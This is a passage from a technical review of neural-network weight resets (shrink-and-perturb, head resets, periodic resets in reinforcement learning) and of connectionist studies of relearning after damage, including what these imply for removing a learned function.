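Ash and Adams found that shrinking and perturbing all the layers worked, but doing so to only the last layer was no better than an ordinary warm start. Reducing confidence at the output is therefore not sufficient. In one experiment, they trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, adding 1,000 images at a time and applying the method to all the layers before each round. With λ = 0.6, the network matched the accuracy of networks trained from scratch in much less time. Smaller values of λ gave better accuracy but required longer training, though still less than starting from scratch.

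A second explanation concerns the size of the training steps. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, describe shrink-and-perturb as a way to make it easier for training to leave the region of weights where it has settled. They work with the effective learning rate, which measures steps relative to the size of the weights. For ordinary gradient descent in a network whose output does not change when all its weights shrink together, it is

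effective learning rate = η ÷ ‖θ‖²,

where η is the learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. Halving every weight makes the effective rate four times as high. In such a network, shrinking erases nothing. It only makes each later update count for more.

If this is the main benefit, a higher learning rate should work without any reset, and it did in experiments by Lyle and colleagues. They trained convolutional networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 and then on the full set, keeping the weights from growing and raising the learning rate again for the second phase. All three groups of networks ended with the same accuracy on new images. The higher rate works by letting the network overwrite features it learned early. So with shrink-and-perturb, some old features may well disappear, but mainly during the training that follows the reset.

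Shin, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *DASH*, trace the warm-start problem to memorization. In their simplified model of training, each picture contains features it shares with others in its class, such as a cat's face, and incidental details, such as the grass behind one particular cat. The network learns a feature only if it occurs in enough of the pictures the network cannot yet classify. Otherwise, the network memorizes the incidental details of those pictures, and the pictures stop contributing to training.

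Suppose a network learns a feature only if at least 50 unsolved pictures contain it, and each installment of data has 30 pictures with the feature. The network memorizes the 30 in the first installment. When the second arrives, a warm-started network has only 30 unsolved pictures with the feature, so it memorizes those too. A fresh network trained on both installments sees all 60 together and learns the feature.

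The ideal reset would erase memorized details and keep the features. Ash and Adams's shrink-and-perturb shrinks all the weights equally, while DASH shrinks some more than others depending on their direction, to protect useful features. Shin and colleagues tested DASH by training a ResNet on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, supplied in 50 installments. DASH gave better accuracy than either shrink-and-perturb or fresh starts, and training took fewer steps. If their account is right, these methods work partly by forgetting, and they should erase the details of individual pictures while keeping the ability to recognize a class.

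Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, object that standard resets are hard to tune because mild ones do not restore plasticity and aggressive ones erase useful knowledge. They replace each weight matrix W with

W(WᵀW)^(−1/2),

the closest matrix to W that does not stretch some directions more than others. If W stretches three directions by factors of 4, 1 and 0.1, the new matrix stretches each by 1. It keeps the directions the network has learned but evens out their strengths, so a faint one becomes ten times stronger. FIRE beat both ordinary continued training and standard resets on image, language and game-playing or control tasks. A reset can therefore alter weights a great deal and improve later learning while deliberately preserving part of their structure.

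### Comparison with resetting the head

Resetting only the head, the last layers that turn a network's internal signals into answers, is the main rival to weakening all the weights. Lee and colleagues compared the two after the harsh first round described above. Their version of shrink-and-perturb uses no noise and moves the weights back toward their starting values:

new weights = 0.8 × starting weights + 0.2 × current weights

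The network keeps a fifth of the change that training made to each weight. This reset improved accuracy in all four combinations of network and dataset. Resetting the head helped only in VGG, where the head holds 18% of the weights. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) also found that both resets worked well in a VGG network, sometimes better than a fresh start.

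The ranking reversed in DrQ, a game-playing system whose head holds about 90% of its weights. Lee and colleagues tested it on 26 Atari games and averaged the scores after leaving out the best and worst results. Shrink-and-perturb lowered this average from 0.243 to 0.139, while resetting the head every 20,000 steps raised it to 0.332. Which reset works better, and how much useful learning it erases, depends on the network.

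Their own method, Hare and Tortoise, uses no random values. The hare is the network in ordinary training. The tortoise is a copy whose weights are updated at every step to 99.9% of their previous values plus 0.1% of the hare's. Every ten passes through the data, the hare restarts from the tortoise's weights, which discards its most recent changes and keeps those that have lasted. The method outperformed fresh networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but shrink-and-perturb did better on Tiny ImageNet, where warm starts did the most damage.

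Lee and colleagues also tested networks with limited access to old data. They divided each dataset into ten parts and let the networks store only 5,000 examples. On Tiny ImageNet, the advantage of shrink-and-perturb over Hare and Tortoise became smaller. They interpret this as a sign that ordinary resets lose information that would have been useful later. When all the old data are available, a network can relearn that information through further training, so the loss does not show in its final accuracy.

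### Continuous training and growing language models

*Same Accuracy, Twice as Fast* (Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars, 2025) studies how much computation can be saved by starting from an old network when all the old data is still available. A ResNet was trained on 70 of the classes in CIFAR-100, then on all 100. Ordinary continued training reached 65.26% accuracy, slightly below the 65.92% of a fresh network. Applying shrink-and-perturb before the second round raised accuracy to 66.43%, and the network matched the fresh network's final accuracy in 1.2 times fewer steps, a savings score of about 0.17.

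Shrink-and-perturb multiplied the old weights by 0.4 and added random starting weights multiplied by 0.001. If the old and random weights were similar in size, the learned part of each weight was about 400 times as large as the noise, so this step could have erased very little from the weights.

The result also shows that relearning speed is a flawed measure of what survives. The network that kept all its weights unchanged never reached the target accuracy, while the one with weakened weights reached it early. A network can be slow to reach a target because it has lost plasticity, even if it still holds everything it learned. Slow relearning after a reset therefore doesn't prove that a function was removed unless the comparison network is equally able to learn.

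In *CoPeP* (2026), both shrink-and-perturb and Hare and Tortoise beat ordinary continued training on protein language models. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) use shrink-and-perturb to initialize a larger language model from a smaller one in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* They multiply the small model's weights by 0.4, place them inside larger matrices otherwise filled with zeros, and add noise to every entry. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √width, a common scale for random starting weights, so it is far stronger than in the CIFAR-100 experiment.

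Older growth methods such as Net2Net make the larger model initially produce the same outputs as the small one. Mallik and colleagues found this unnecessary. Their grown models regained the small model's performance within a few training steps, then generally trained faster than new models of the same size. They also outperformed models grown with Net2Net. The grown models relearned language in general from the training text, but a new model trained on the same text improved more slowly at first, so the inherited weights must have provided the head start despite the shrinking and the noise.

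Across models of 14 million to 1.2 billion weights, doubling the model's size gave the most reliable advantage. With much larger increases, the inherited weights made up so little of the new model that training from scratch worked as well. The advantage was greatest with at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per weight, and it faded with longer training. This fading is not evidence that the reset erased the original function, since a model trained from scratch eventually learns the same things.

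All these studies count shrink-and-perturb as successful if the network performs well after further training, preferably sooner than a fresh one. Keeping the learned function helps with this, so success doesn't show that the function was erased. Anyone who uses shrinking and noise to remove a capability needs to test separately whether it is gone.

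## What comes back when the original training data are still available?

A network that retrains on all its old data can recover a function even if the reset erased it completely. The clearest cases come from reinforcement learning, where researchers often reset an entire network and keep the data.

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a situation, acts and receives a reward, and training adjusts its neural networks to increase the reward it receives. One of these networks, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will bring in the long run. Many agents also have an actor, a network that chooses the actions. The agent gathers its own training data by acting, so an agent that performs badly also has to learn from the data its bad actions produce.

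Many agents save their experience in a replay buffer. Each entry records a situation, the agent's action, the reward and the next situation. The agent trains on random batches from the buffer, so it can reuse the same entry many times. The replay ratio is the number of training updates per step in the environment. A high ratio lets the agent learn more from each experience, but it also makes overfitting more likely, meaning that the network fits the peculiarities of a few examples and does worse on others.

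### The primacy bias

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) showed that agents can overfit their earliest experiences so badly that later learning suffers. In a deliberately extreme test, an agent learning to make a simulated four-legged robot run collected 100 experiences, made 100,000 updates on them and then trained normally. It still had not recovered after almost a million new experiences.

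Bad data might explain such a failure, since a poor agent explores poorly. To check, the researchers took the replay buffer of an agent that had done badly on the same task after training with nine updates per step, and gave it to a new agent with random weights. The new agent learned fast and approached the best possible performance. The data were good enough, but the old agent couldn't use them because of its weights, so the savings from earlier training were negative in this case.

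### Periodic resets

Their remedy is to give some or all layers new random weights at regular intervals while keeping the buffer. They tried it on three existing agents:

| Agent | Task | Layers reset | Steps between resets | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games, from screen images | Last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | Simulated robots, from numerical measurements | All | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
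| DrQ | Simulated robots, from camera images | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

The scores are averages over the middle half of the results. On the Atari scale, random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. The maximum score on the robot tasks is 1,000.

Resets helped most at high replay ratios. With 32 updates per step, they raised SAC's score from 301 to 651. With one update per step, SAC scored 401 with resets and 500 without, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Resets also hurt in some individual games, such as Pong, where SPR's average fell from 2.1 to −9.0. A reset does some harm itself, so it helps overall only if the old weights were doing enough harm. Milder remedies worked less well. SAC scored 412 with weight decay and 219 with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

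On a task where SAC showed no sign of the primacy bias, the agent's performance dropped sharply after each reset and returned to its old level within a few thousand steps. Recovery took little new experience but a lot of training, because the agent made 32 updates per step, or 96,000 updates in 3,000 steps.

Even a short collapse in performance is a problem for an agent that has to keep working. *AltNet* (2025) identifies these drops as the main drawback of full resets. *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (2023) avoids them by keeping several networks and resetting one at a time, so the others can still choose good actions.

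### Data or surviving weights?

A full reset of SAC leaves no trained weights, and Nikishin and colleagues also cleared the running averages that its training algorithm keeps. The result is equivalent to a fresh network given the same full replay buffer, so comparing the two would be uninformative. All of the recovery has to come from data, either stored or newly collected.

In DrQ, the first four layers, which process the camera image, survive every reset. When the researchers also emptied the buffer of stored experience at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch, so the surviving layers were no substitute for that experience. The comparison probably understates how much these layers help, though, because an agent with an empty buffer again trains on a handful of experiences, which is how the primacy bias arises.

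Nikishin and colleagues suggest thinking of the buffer as a model of the world. After a reset, the agent has lost its behavior but still has a record of what its actions led to, and it can work out a good behavior from this record.

Surviving weights did matter in the Atari games. Resetting only SPR's last layer worked slightly better than resetting the last two, and resetting the whole network noticeably hurt performance. Every version kept the buffer of stored data, so the difference points to what the earlier layers had learned about reading the screen. The researchers suspect that such features are harder to learn in Atari than in the robot tasks. SPR also had only 20,000 steps between resets to relearn them, which may have contributed.

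Image classifiers show a similar advantage for partial resets. Zaidi and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 with the same total amount of training and no other protection against overfitting. A ResNet reached 83.8% accuracy without resets and 88.8% with shrink-and-perturb. Complete resets gave only 84.0%, even though each new network also learned from the outputs of the previous one (distillation). The networks could relearn the task from the training images after a complete reset, but their accuracy fell further and took longer to recover because none of the old weights survived.

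The exact starting values hardly mattered when training continued after the reset. In one test, Nikishin and colleagues returned DrQ's layers to their original random values instead of drawing new ones, and performance was almost identical. In the MNIST networks, which received no training after the reset, the same choice determined whether the network worked at all.

### Why the early damage stays away

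SAC keeps all its experience, including the early entries that caused the overfitting. One might therefore expect training on these data after a reset to restore the overfitting as well as the good performance.

Part of the answer is that the buffer preserves the experiences but not the order in which the network learned from them. Suppose an agent adds one experience per step and then trains on a random batch of B entries. At step t the buffer holds t entries, so each one appears on average B/t times in that batch. By step T, an experience from step s has served about

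B × (1/s + 1/(s+1) + … + 1/T) ≈ B × ln(T/s)

times. At step 200,000, this comes to 5.3B for an experience from step 1,000 and 0.69B for one from step 100,000. The early experience has had nearly eight times as much influence, much of it while there was little else to learn from. After a reset, the new network has seen neither, and both are equally likely to appear in the next batch. The first 1,000 experiences are now just 0.5% of the buffer. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, likewise explain the benefit of resets as the removal of this ordering bias.

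Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, doubt that overfitting is the main problem. A critic learns partly from its own estimates, so its errors can compound. The researchers collected 1,000 experiences in a simpler robot task and trained SAC on them for up to 100,000 updates. The critic's estimates became absurdly large, even for situations in the training data, where an overfitted critic should be accurate. In many runs the agents eventually recovered, but they took longer the more they had trained on the first experiences.

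They then changed the critic so that the signal entering its last layer always had length one. After the same early overtraining, the modified agent began to learn immediately, without a reset. Across a set of robot tasks, it did about as well with 8 updates per step as a standard agent did with resets and 32 updates per step. This is good evidence that runaway estimates cause much of what Nikishin and colleagues attributed to overfitting. It is also consistent with a result in the original paper, where DrQ's critic severely overestimated the value of its actions on a task in which a simulated robot has to stand, and the agent earned almost no reward. With resets, DrQ learned to do the task almost perfectly.

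On either account, the harm came from how training had gone, so training on the same data will not necessarily cause it again, though it can recur under the right conditions. Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC with noisy observations and reset all its networks every 200,000 steps. They measured plasticity by adding random offsets to a network's outputs and checking how much of the resulting error it could remove in a fixed number of updates. Plasticity dropped again after the early resets, but less each time, until the later cycles showed almost no loss. Perhaps the growing buffer protects each new network better than the one before. Resets improved learning on the two harder tasks of the three, and the overall advantage of resetting grew with the noise in the observations.

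### Forgetting and relearning in image classifiers

An image classifier does not gather its own data, so its training set can stay the same before and after a reset. In *The Impact of Reinitialization on Generalization in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alabdulmohsin, Maennel and Keysers (2021) begin with an artificial example that shows what can still change. They use "reinitialization" to mean drawing new random weights. Each input in the example has 128 numbers. The first three encode one of eight classes, and the other 125 are noise. With 256 training examples, a network can classify every one correctly by using accidental patterns in the noise.

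A small network trained without interruption reached 100% on the training examples and 50.7% on new ones. The researchers then trained networks for the same number of steps but repeatedly re-randomized some of the weights:

| Weights re-randomized between rounds | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|
| None | 50.7% |
| Last layers only | 68.6% |
| All layers above a boundary that moves up over time | 72.3% |
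| A random subset | 72.9% |

Every network again reached 100% accuracy on the training examples, but the networks had not returned to the same solution. The noise is unrelated to the class of a new example, so higher accuracy on new examples must come from better use of the three informative numbers.

Some of the moving-boundary method's benefit may come from scaling the surviving layers back to their original size, rather than from re-randomizing the others. In a harder version of the task with moderate weight decay, scaling all the layers back without re-randomizing any gave 89% accuracy, compared with 85% for the full method and 54% for uninterrupted training. The researchers note that rescaling alone helps much less with real images. On 12 image datasets, re-randomization generally improved accuracy when there was little training data and seemed to offer no benefit on large datasets.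 Retraining also went faster in later rounds, which suggests that the network was relying more on the surviving lower layers.

Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, offer a general account of such results, which they call forget-and-relearn. A useful reset lowers training accuracy but preserves some of what the network learned. Retraining then strengthens the surviving features that repeatedly prove useful. The method works best when the reset mainly removes what hinders generalization. In a small MNIST network, resetting a random subset of the weights lowered accuracy more on mislabeled examples than on correctly labeled ones, even when the network had fit both groups just before the reset.

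Researchers trained a ResNet18 on a small set of flower pictures, re-randomized the later layers, which hold 75% of its weights, and retrained it. After ten rounds of training, accuracy on new pictures was 70.87%, against 66.89% for a network trained without interruption for the same total time. When they re-randomized the early layers instead, accuracy was worse than with no resets, even though these layers hold only 6% or 25% of the weights, depending on where the reset stopped.

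The benefit of resetting the later layers came largely from changes in the early layers, which were kept. When the researchers froze the early layers after the first round, relearning the later ones brought no significant gain, so the improvement didn't come simply from giving the later layers a second chance to learn from well-trained early layers. In another version, the researchers gave the later layers new random values in each round and froze them there, so that only the early layers and the output layer could learn. Accuracy still improved substantially, but it improved much less if the frozen layers had the same random values every time. Changing the random layers in each round favored early-layer features that were useful with all of them.

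Zhou, Vani and colleagues chose the later layers partly because they expected difficult pictures to depend more on those layers. Maini and colleagues found that memorized examples are scattered through the network, which weakens that reason, but the freezing experiments do not rely on that expectation.

These gains depend heavily on how else the network is trained. Zaidi and colleagues trained more than 15,000 models to find out when resets help. The five-point gain from shrink-and-perturb on CIFAR-10 disappeared when they added well-tuned data augmentation, weight decay and a falling learning rate. The network then reached 95.0% accuracy without resets and 94.7% with them. Resets still helped when some training labels were wrong. On Tiny ImageNet with 40% random labels, shrink-and-perturb combined with distillation raised accuracy by more than 15 points. Zaidi and colleagues suspect that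 networks learn wrong labels late, so frequent resets prevent them from fitting those labels confidently.

Retraining on the original data brings back what the data and the training goal require, including the ability to run, high accuracy on the training pictures, and correct answers for the difficult pictures that a reset had harmed most. The network need not produce these answers in the same way. After repeated resets, for example, the flower network's early layers determined more of its answers. Habits that the data allow but do not require, such as relying on accidental noise or favoring the first experiences, may not return. Wrong labels are part of the data, so the network should relearn them if retrained for long enough. Resetting a network and retraining it on the original data is therefore unsuitable for removing an unwanted function that those data teach.

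### Single units and larger models

Some methods reset only units that do almost nothing. ReDo, the method from *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives each unit a score:

score = the unit's average activity ÷ the average activity of all units in its layer

A unit's activity here is the absolute value of its output. ReDo resets every unit whose activity score is at or below a small threshold. Continual backpropagation, an earlier method, also periodically resets units with low activity. Limiting resets to these units may be too cautious. *DrM* (2023) reports better results on three robot-arm tasks with a method that also changes active units, possibly because this makes the agent explore more.

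Language models also develop inactive, or dormant, units. After long training on one language after another, more than 95% of the feed-forward units in one layer of a 53-million-weight model were dormant, according to *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* But the 12-million-weight model lost more plasticity without a steady rise in dormant units, so resetting these units, which the study did not try, would probably not prevent all of the plasticity loss. The study's fitted trend suggests that a billion-weight model would begin to lose plasticity after about 1.8 trillion tokens.

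In reinforcement learning, whether large networks need resets depends on their design. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that resets greatly improved large networks with all their connections, but didn't help equally large networks with many connections missing and may have slightly harmed them. *SimBa* (2024) describes a design whose performance keeps improving without resets as the replay ratio rises from 2 to 16, though resetting the whole network every 500,000 updates improved it further.

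Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, applied the approach to language models that have finished general training and are learning to prefer better answers to math problems. They trained a Llama model with three billion weights 200 times on one small batch and then on the rest of the data. Its math performance never caught up with that of a normally trained model.

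Their method reuses each batch several times and resets the model before each round of updates:

new weights = α × current weights + (1 − α) × initial weights

They call this shrink-and-perturb, but it is a partial rewinding, because it adds no noise and the "initial weights" are those of the model before this last stage of training. Random values would be a poor choice here because a set of math problems and answers cannot reteach a language model everything it learned from its general training text. SAC, by contrast, can lose all its weights because its buffer contains what it needs to relearn its task.

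## Why can relearning one thing restore another?

Retraining can restore a function even when the retraining data include no examples of it, as in the airplane experiment by Siddiqui and colleagues. Much of the theory behind this comes from small networks that researchers built in the 1980s and 1990s to study memory and brain damage.

Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski first described the effect in 1986, in the book chapter "Learning and Relearning in Boltzmann Machines". They trained a network on 20 associations between written words and meanings, damaged its weights with noise, and retrained it on 18 of the associations. Its performance also improved on the two they had left out.

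In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987), Hinton and Plaut tried to explain why relearning one thing can restore another. Their network had 10 input units, 10 output units and 100 hidden units between them. It learned 100 pairs of random ten-digit binary patterns perfectly after 1,300 passes through the set. They then taught it five new pairs for 400 passes, which degraded the old ones, and retrained it on 50 of the original 100. In the first few passes, the other 50 improved almost as much as the retrained ones. The same happened when they retrained only 10. Since the patterns were random, the network could not have derived the omitted pairs from the retrained ones.

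Hinton and Plaut point out that such a network stores each association across many weights, and each weight serves many associations. Retraining on some of the associations pushes all the weights back toward their old values, which helps the rest. (In their network each connection had two weights, a slow one for lasting knowledge and a fast one that faded, so that the old memories could return temporarily without harming the new ones. The explanation works just as well with one weight per connection.)

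They also estimated the size of the effect for a simpler network with no hidden units, after random noise on the weights. Take two associations, A and B, and compare two small training steps of equal size, one on A and one on B. On average, the step on A improves B by this fraction of what the step on B would achieve:

transfer = n_AB² ÷ (n_A × n_B),

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of inputs that are on in each pattern, and n_AB is the number that are on in both. If noise has raised the weights on the shared inputs, both outputs will tend to be too high, and lowering those weights corrects both. When each of n inputs is on half the time, n_A and n_B are about n/2 and n_AB is about n/4, so the transfer is 1/4.

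If retraining on one association improves it by 1 unit and every other association by 0.25, then retraining on 50 associations improves each omitted one by 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units and each retrained one by 1 + 49 × 0.25 = 13.25. The ratio of these improvements is 0.94, close to what the researchers saw in simulations of networks without hidden units. With 10 retrained associations, the ratio is 2.5 ÷ 3.25 = 0.77.

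The figure of 1/4 depends on the inputs being either 0 or 1, because two such patterns always overlap. If inputs can also be −1, the overlaps tend to cancel, and the transfer between two associations shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But a larger network can hold more associations, which makes up for the weaker transfer between any two. These results apply only to the start of retraining, and the transfer weakens as retraining continues.

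### Recovery from an unrelated task

Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, found that recovery does not require retraining on any of the old associations. They used the same kind of network and the same number of random pairs as Hinton and Plaut. After damaging the trained network, they taught it five new pairs and tracked its performance on the original 100.

When the damage came from random noise, performance on the old pairs improved in 65.3% of 380 runs after one pass through the new data. When training ended after 50 passes, more than half the runs still performed better than they had just after the damage. When the damage came from learning another five pairs, 63.4% of runs improved at first, but the share fell below half after the fifth pass. These figures don't measure how much each run improved.

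One proposed explanation is geometric. All the weights together define one point in a space with a dimension for each weight. The damage moves this point a certain distance from the original solution in a random direction, so it lands somewhere on a sphere around that solution. Training on the new task then moves the point toward that task's solution, which is far away. If the path passes through the inside of the sphere, the weights at first get closer to the original solution. The path misses the inside only if the damage happened to move the weights toward the new task's solution, onto the small cap of the sphere that faces it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given one, so the path is very unlikely to miss.

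The argument therefore predicts recovery in nearly every run of a large network, far more than the observed rate of about 65%. Harvey and Stone attribute the gap to their assumptions. Training does not move the weights in a straight line, and a new task has many solutions, so the nearest one depends on where the weights start. Damage from other training is not random either, which could explain why recovery was so brief in that case. They also report Hinton's suggestion that training on anything new may make the outputs less extreme, which can lower the average squared error even if no memory is recovered.

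### How much returns after noise

Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, worked out the size of the effect exactly for a linear network, whose output is simply the weighted sum of its inputs. The name plays on the saying that there is no such thing as a free lunch. In an earlier experiment, people had learned the layout of a scrambled keyboard and partly forgotten it. Relearning some of the letter positions also brought back others. (Not every study of human memory finds this.)

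A case with two weights shows what happens. Suppose the correct weights are (2, 1). The first association has input (1, 0) and the second has input (0.6, 0.8), and the correct output for both is 2. Noise now adds 1 to the first weight, so the weights are (3, 1) and the outputs are 3 and 2.6. Relearning the second association moves the weights by the shortest route to a point where its output is correct:

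(3, 1) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.64, 0.52)

The first output is now 2.64. Its squared error has fallen from 1 to 0.41, although the network did not train on the first association. If the noise adds 1 to the second weight instead, the first output is still correct before relearning. Relearning the second association then lowers it to 1.52, which raises its squared error from 0 to 0.23. Relearning does harm in this case, but the average error over the two cases still falls, from 0.5 to 0.32.

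In general, a network with n weights learns n₁ + n₂ associations perfectly, where n₁ + n₂ is at most n. Call its weights at that point w₀. Noise changes them to w₀ + v, and the network then relearns n₂ of the associations completely, without training on the other n₁. Consider one of these omitted associations, with input x. Its output was correct before the noise, so its error is now v·x, the weighted sum that the noise alone produces. If the inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error is

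E[(v·x)²] = v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ² = ‖v‖²,

the squared length of the noise.

Gradient descent can change the weights only along combinations of the inputs it trains on. It therefore ends at the nearest set of weights that gets all n₂ relearned associations right. The old weights w₀ also get them right, so relearning has to remove exactly the part of the noise that lies along the relearned inputs. It leaves the rest untouched. Those inputs span n₂ of the n possible directions, and random noise has no preferred direction, so on average a share n₂/n of its squared length lies in the part that relearning removes. For each omitted association,

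expected squared error after relearning = (1 − n₂/n) × ‖v‖².

The expected recovery is the difference, (n₂/n) × ‖v‖². With noise of squared length 1, it is simply n₂/n.

In a network with 100 weights and two sets of 50 associations, relearning one set lowers the expected error on the other from 1 to 0.5. Stone and Jupp simulated this 1,000 times and got an average recovery of about 0.5, as predicted. The average was the same for a network with two weights and one association in each set, but the individual results varied much more, and some were negative.

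They also prove that recovery is always more likely than harm. Each noise vector that makes relearning harmful has a mirror image for which relearning helps by at least as much. With two weights, the probability of recovery is 0.68. For the network with 100 weights, their formula gives a minimum probability of about 0.90. This minimum approaches 1 as the network grows, provided both sets grow with it.

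Recovery is smaller in networks with more spare weights. Relearning 90 associations gives an expected recovery of 0.90 in a network with 100 weights but only 0.09 in one with 1,000, because the same inputs cover a much smaller share of the directions in which noise can change the weights.

This effect does not require the two sets to resemble each other, so a control set that was never taught would not show the same gain. Stone and Jupp also consider a network that learns n₂ new associations instead of relearning old ones, a setup similar to Harvey and Stone's experiment. The new inputs remove the same share of the noise on average, but the new targets also pull the weights away from w₀, so the expected recovery is smaller and can be negative.

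### Why decay does the opposite

A year later, Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, changed only how the network forgets. They multiplied every weight by the same factor, such as 0.6, instead of adding noise. Relearning one set of associations then worsened the network's performance on the other set.

After the decay, each output is r times its correct value, so an omitted association with target d has an error of size (1 − r)d. If the targets have variance 1, the expected squared error is (1 − r)², or 0.16 when r = 0.6.

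To correct the relearned set, gradient descent adds (1 − r)u to the weights, where u is the smallest set of weights that would produce all the relearned targets. The output for the omitted association becomes

r × d + (1 − r) × (u·x).

The first term is what the network still remembers, a faint but accurate copy of the answer. The second has nothing to do with the answer, because u depends only on the relearned set. It is interference, and it adds to the error:

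expected squared error after relearning = (1 − r)² × (1 + ‖u‖²).

For random inputs and targets of this kind, ‖u‖² averages n₂ ÷ (n − n₂ − 1). With 100 weights and 50 relearned associations, that is 50/49, or about 1. The error on each omitted association therefore rises by about (1 − r)², which roughly doubles it. When r = 0.6, the error rises from 0.16 to about 0.32. Stone and Jupp's simulations of this network, with 100 runs for each amount of decay, followed the same formula.

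Relearning moves the weights closer to w₀ after decay, just as it does after noise. But the weights can come closer to the old solution while an old memory gets worse, so Hinton and Plaut's explanation, that the weights return toward their old values, is incomplete. Decay makes every output too small by the same factor, and multiplying all the weights by 1/r would correct every output. Relearning instead changes the weights in a way that corrects half the outputs and leaves the other half with both the original shortfall and the interference.

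Some memory of the omitted set can remain even when relearning increases the error on it. The decayed network ends with a squared error of 0.32 on that set, and its answers are still mostly right. A never-taught network that starts with all its weights at zero and learns only the relearned set is the case r = 0, so its squared error on the omitted set rises from 1 to about 2.

### Shrinking and noise together

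Shrink-and-perturb combines decay with noise, for which the two results imply opposite effects. Neither of Stone and Jupp's papers treats the combination, so the prediction below is deduced from them and is not a published result.

Let the reset weights be r × w₀ + ε, where ε is random noise with mean zero, independent of everything the network has learned, and squared length s. The error on an omitted association is then ε·x − (1 − r)d. Squaring it gives

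(ε·x)² − 2(1 − r) × d × (ε·x) + (1 − r)².

(The last term uses the average of d², which is 1.) The middle term is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages to zero. The same happens after relearning, and the effects of noise and decay simply add. With 100 weights and two sets of 50, the expected squared error on the omitted set is

before relearning: (1 − r)² + s
after relearning: about 2(1 − r)² + s/2.

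Relearning doubles the error from shrinking and halves the error from noise. With r = 0.6, the total error falls from 1.16 to about 0.82 when s = 1, but rises from 0.26 to about 0.37 when s = 0.1.

Squared error counts a faint correct answer as partly wrong, but accuracy does not. The nearest equivalent of accuracy in this model is to make every target +1 or −1 and count how often the output has the right sign. The same assumptions give both measures:

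| Reset | Squared error, before → after relearning the other half | Correct signs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only, s = 1 | 1.00 → 0.50 | 84% → 92% |
| Shrinking only, r = 0.6 | 0.16 → 0.32 | 100% → 93% |
| Shrinking and strong noise, r = 0.6, s = 1 | 1.16 → 0.82 | 73% → 77% |
| Shrinking and weak noise, r = 0.6, s = 0.1 | 0.26 → 0.37 | 97% → 90% |
| Never taught, weights start at zero | 1.00 → 2.00 | no answer → 50% |

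The two measures show the same direction of change in every reset but give different estimates of how much harm the reset itself did. Shrinking alone leaves every sign correct, and the damage appears only when the network relearns half of what it had originally learned.

Measured by squared error, the effects balance when s = 2(1 − r)². For r = 0.6, that means s = 0.32, or noise with a standard deviation of about 0.057 on each of the 100 weights. Stronger noise should lead to spontaneous recovery, and weaker noise should lead to further loss. Verwimp and colleagues used noise that was tiny compared with the shrunken weights, well within the range where further loss is expected. But their retraining data included all the old classes, so their experiment could not have shown this loss.

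The prediction is a problem for anyone who uses shrink-and-perturb to remove a function. Strong noise does more damage at first, but later training on other material repairs part of it. Weak noise and shrinking leave the function almost intact at first but make it easier for later training to damage. In all three combinations that include shrinking, the network still does much better on the omitted half than a network that never learned it.

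### Where the damage lies

A linear network has a single layer of weights, so the model cannot predict whether damage is easier to undo in some places than in others. Plaut (1992), in *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, tested this with a network that had learned the meanings of 40 short written words. One part of the network turned letters into an approximate meaning through an intermediate layer. Another part, a loop of "clean-up" units, refined this into the exact meaning.

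Plaut lowered the network's accuracy to about 20% by removing either 30% of the connections from the letters to the intermediate layer or 50% of those from the clean-up units to the meaning units. He then retrained the network on half the words and tested it on the other half.

After damage to the clean-up loop, the network relearned quickly, and accuracy on the omitted words rose from 20% to 68%, an improvement 61% as large as that of the retrained words. After damage near the letters, the network took more than twice as long to reach 90% accuracy on the retrained words, and the omitted words did not improve. Damage between the intermediate layer and the meaning units fell in between, with the omitted words improving 24% as much as the retrained words.

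Two resets that cause the same loss of accuracy can therefore lead to very different amounts of spontaneous recovery. Plaut attributes this to differences in what the connections do. Words with similar meanings need similar clean-up, so correcting one word helps others. The connections from the letters have to separate words such as "cat" and "cot", which look alike but have unrelated meanings, so correcting one word there doesn't help another. On this account, recovery depends on how consistent the damaged layer's task is from one example to the next.

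In an image classifier, pictures that look alike usually belong to the same class, and the first layers detect edges and textures that nearly every class needs. By Plaut's reasoning, training on other pictures should easily restore these layers after a reset, so resetting near the input is not always the safer way to remove something.

The choice of retraining examples matters too. In a second experiment, Plaut used 100 artificial words, some close to the typical meaning of their category and some far from it. Retraining on the atypical words restored more of the omitted words than retraining on the typical ones, which worsened performance on the omitted atypical words. Plaut compares this to points scattered around a center, where the average of the outlying points is a good guide to the center but the central points give little information about the outliers. A longer article, Plaut (1996),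 reports the same pattern and the same dependence on where the damage lies. If the pattern holds more widely, a function could seem to be gone after retraining on typical data and return after retraining on atypical data.

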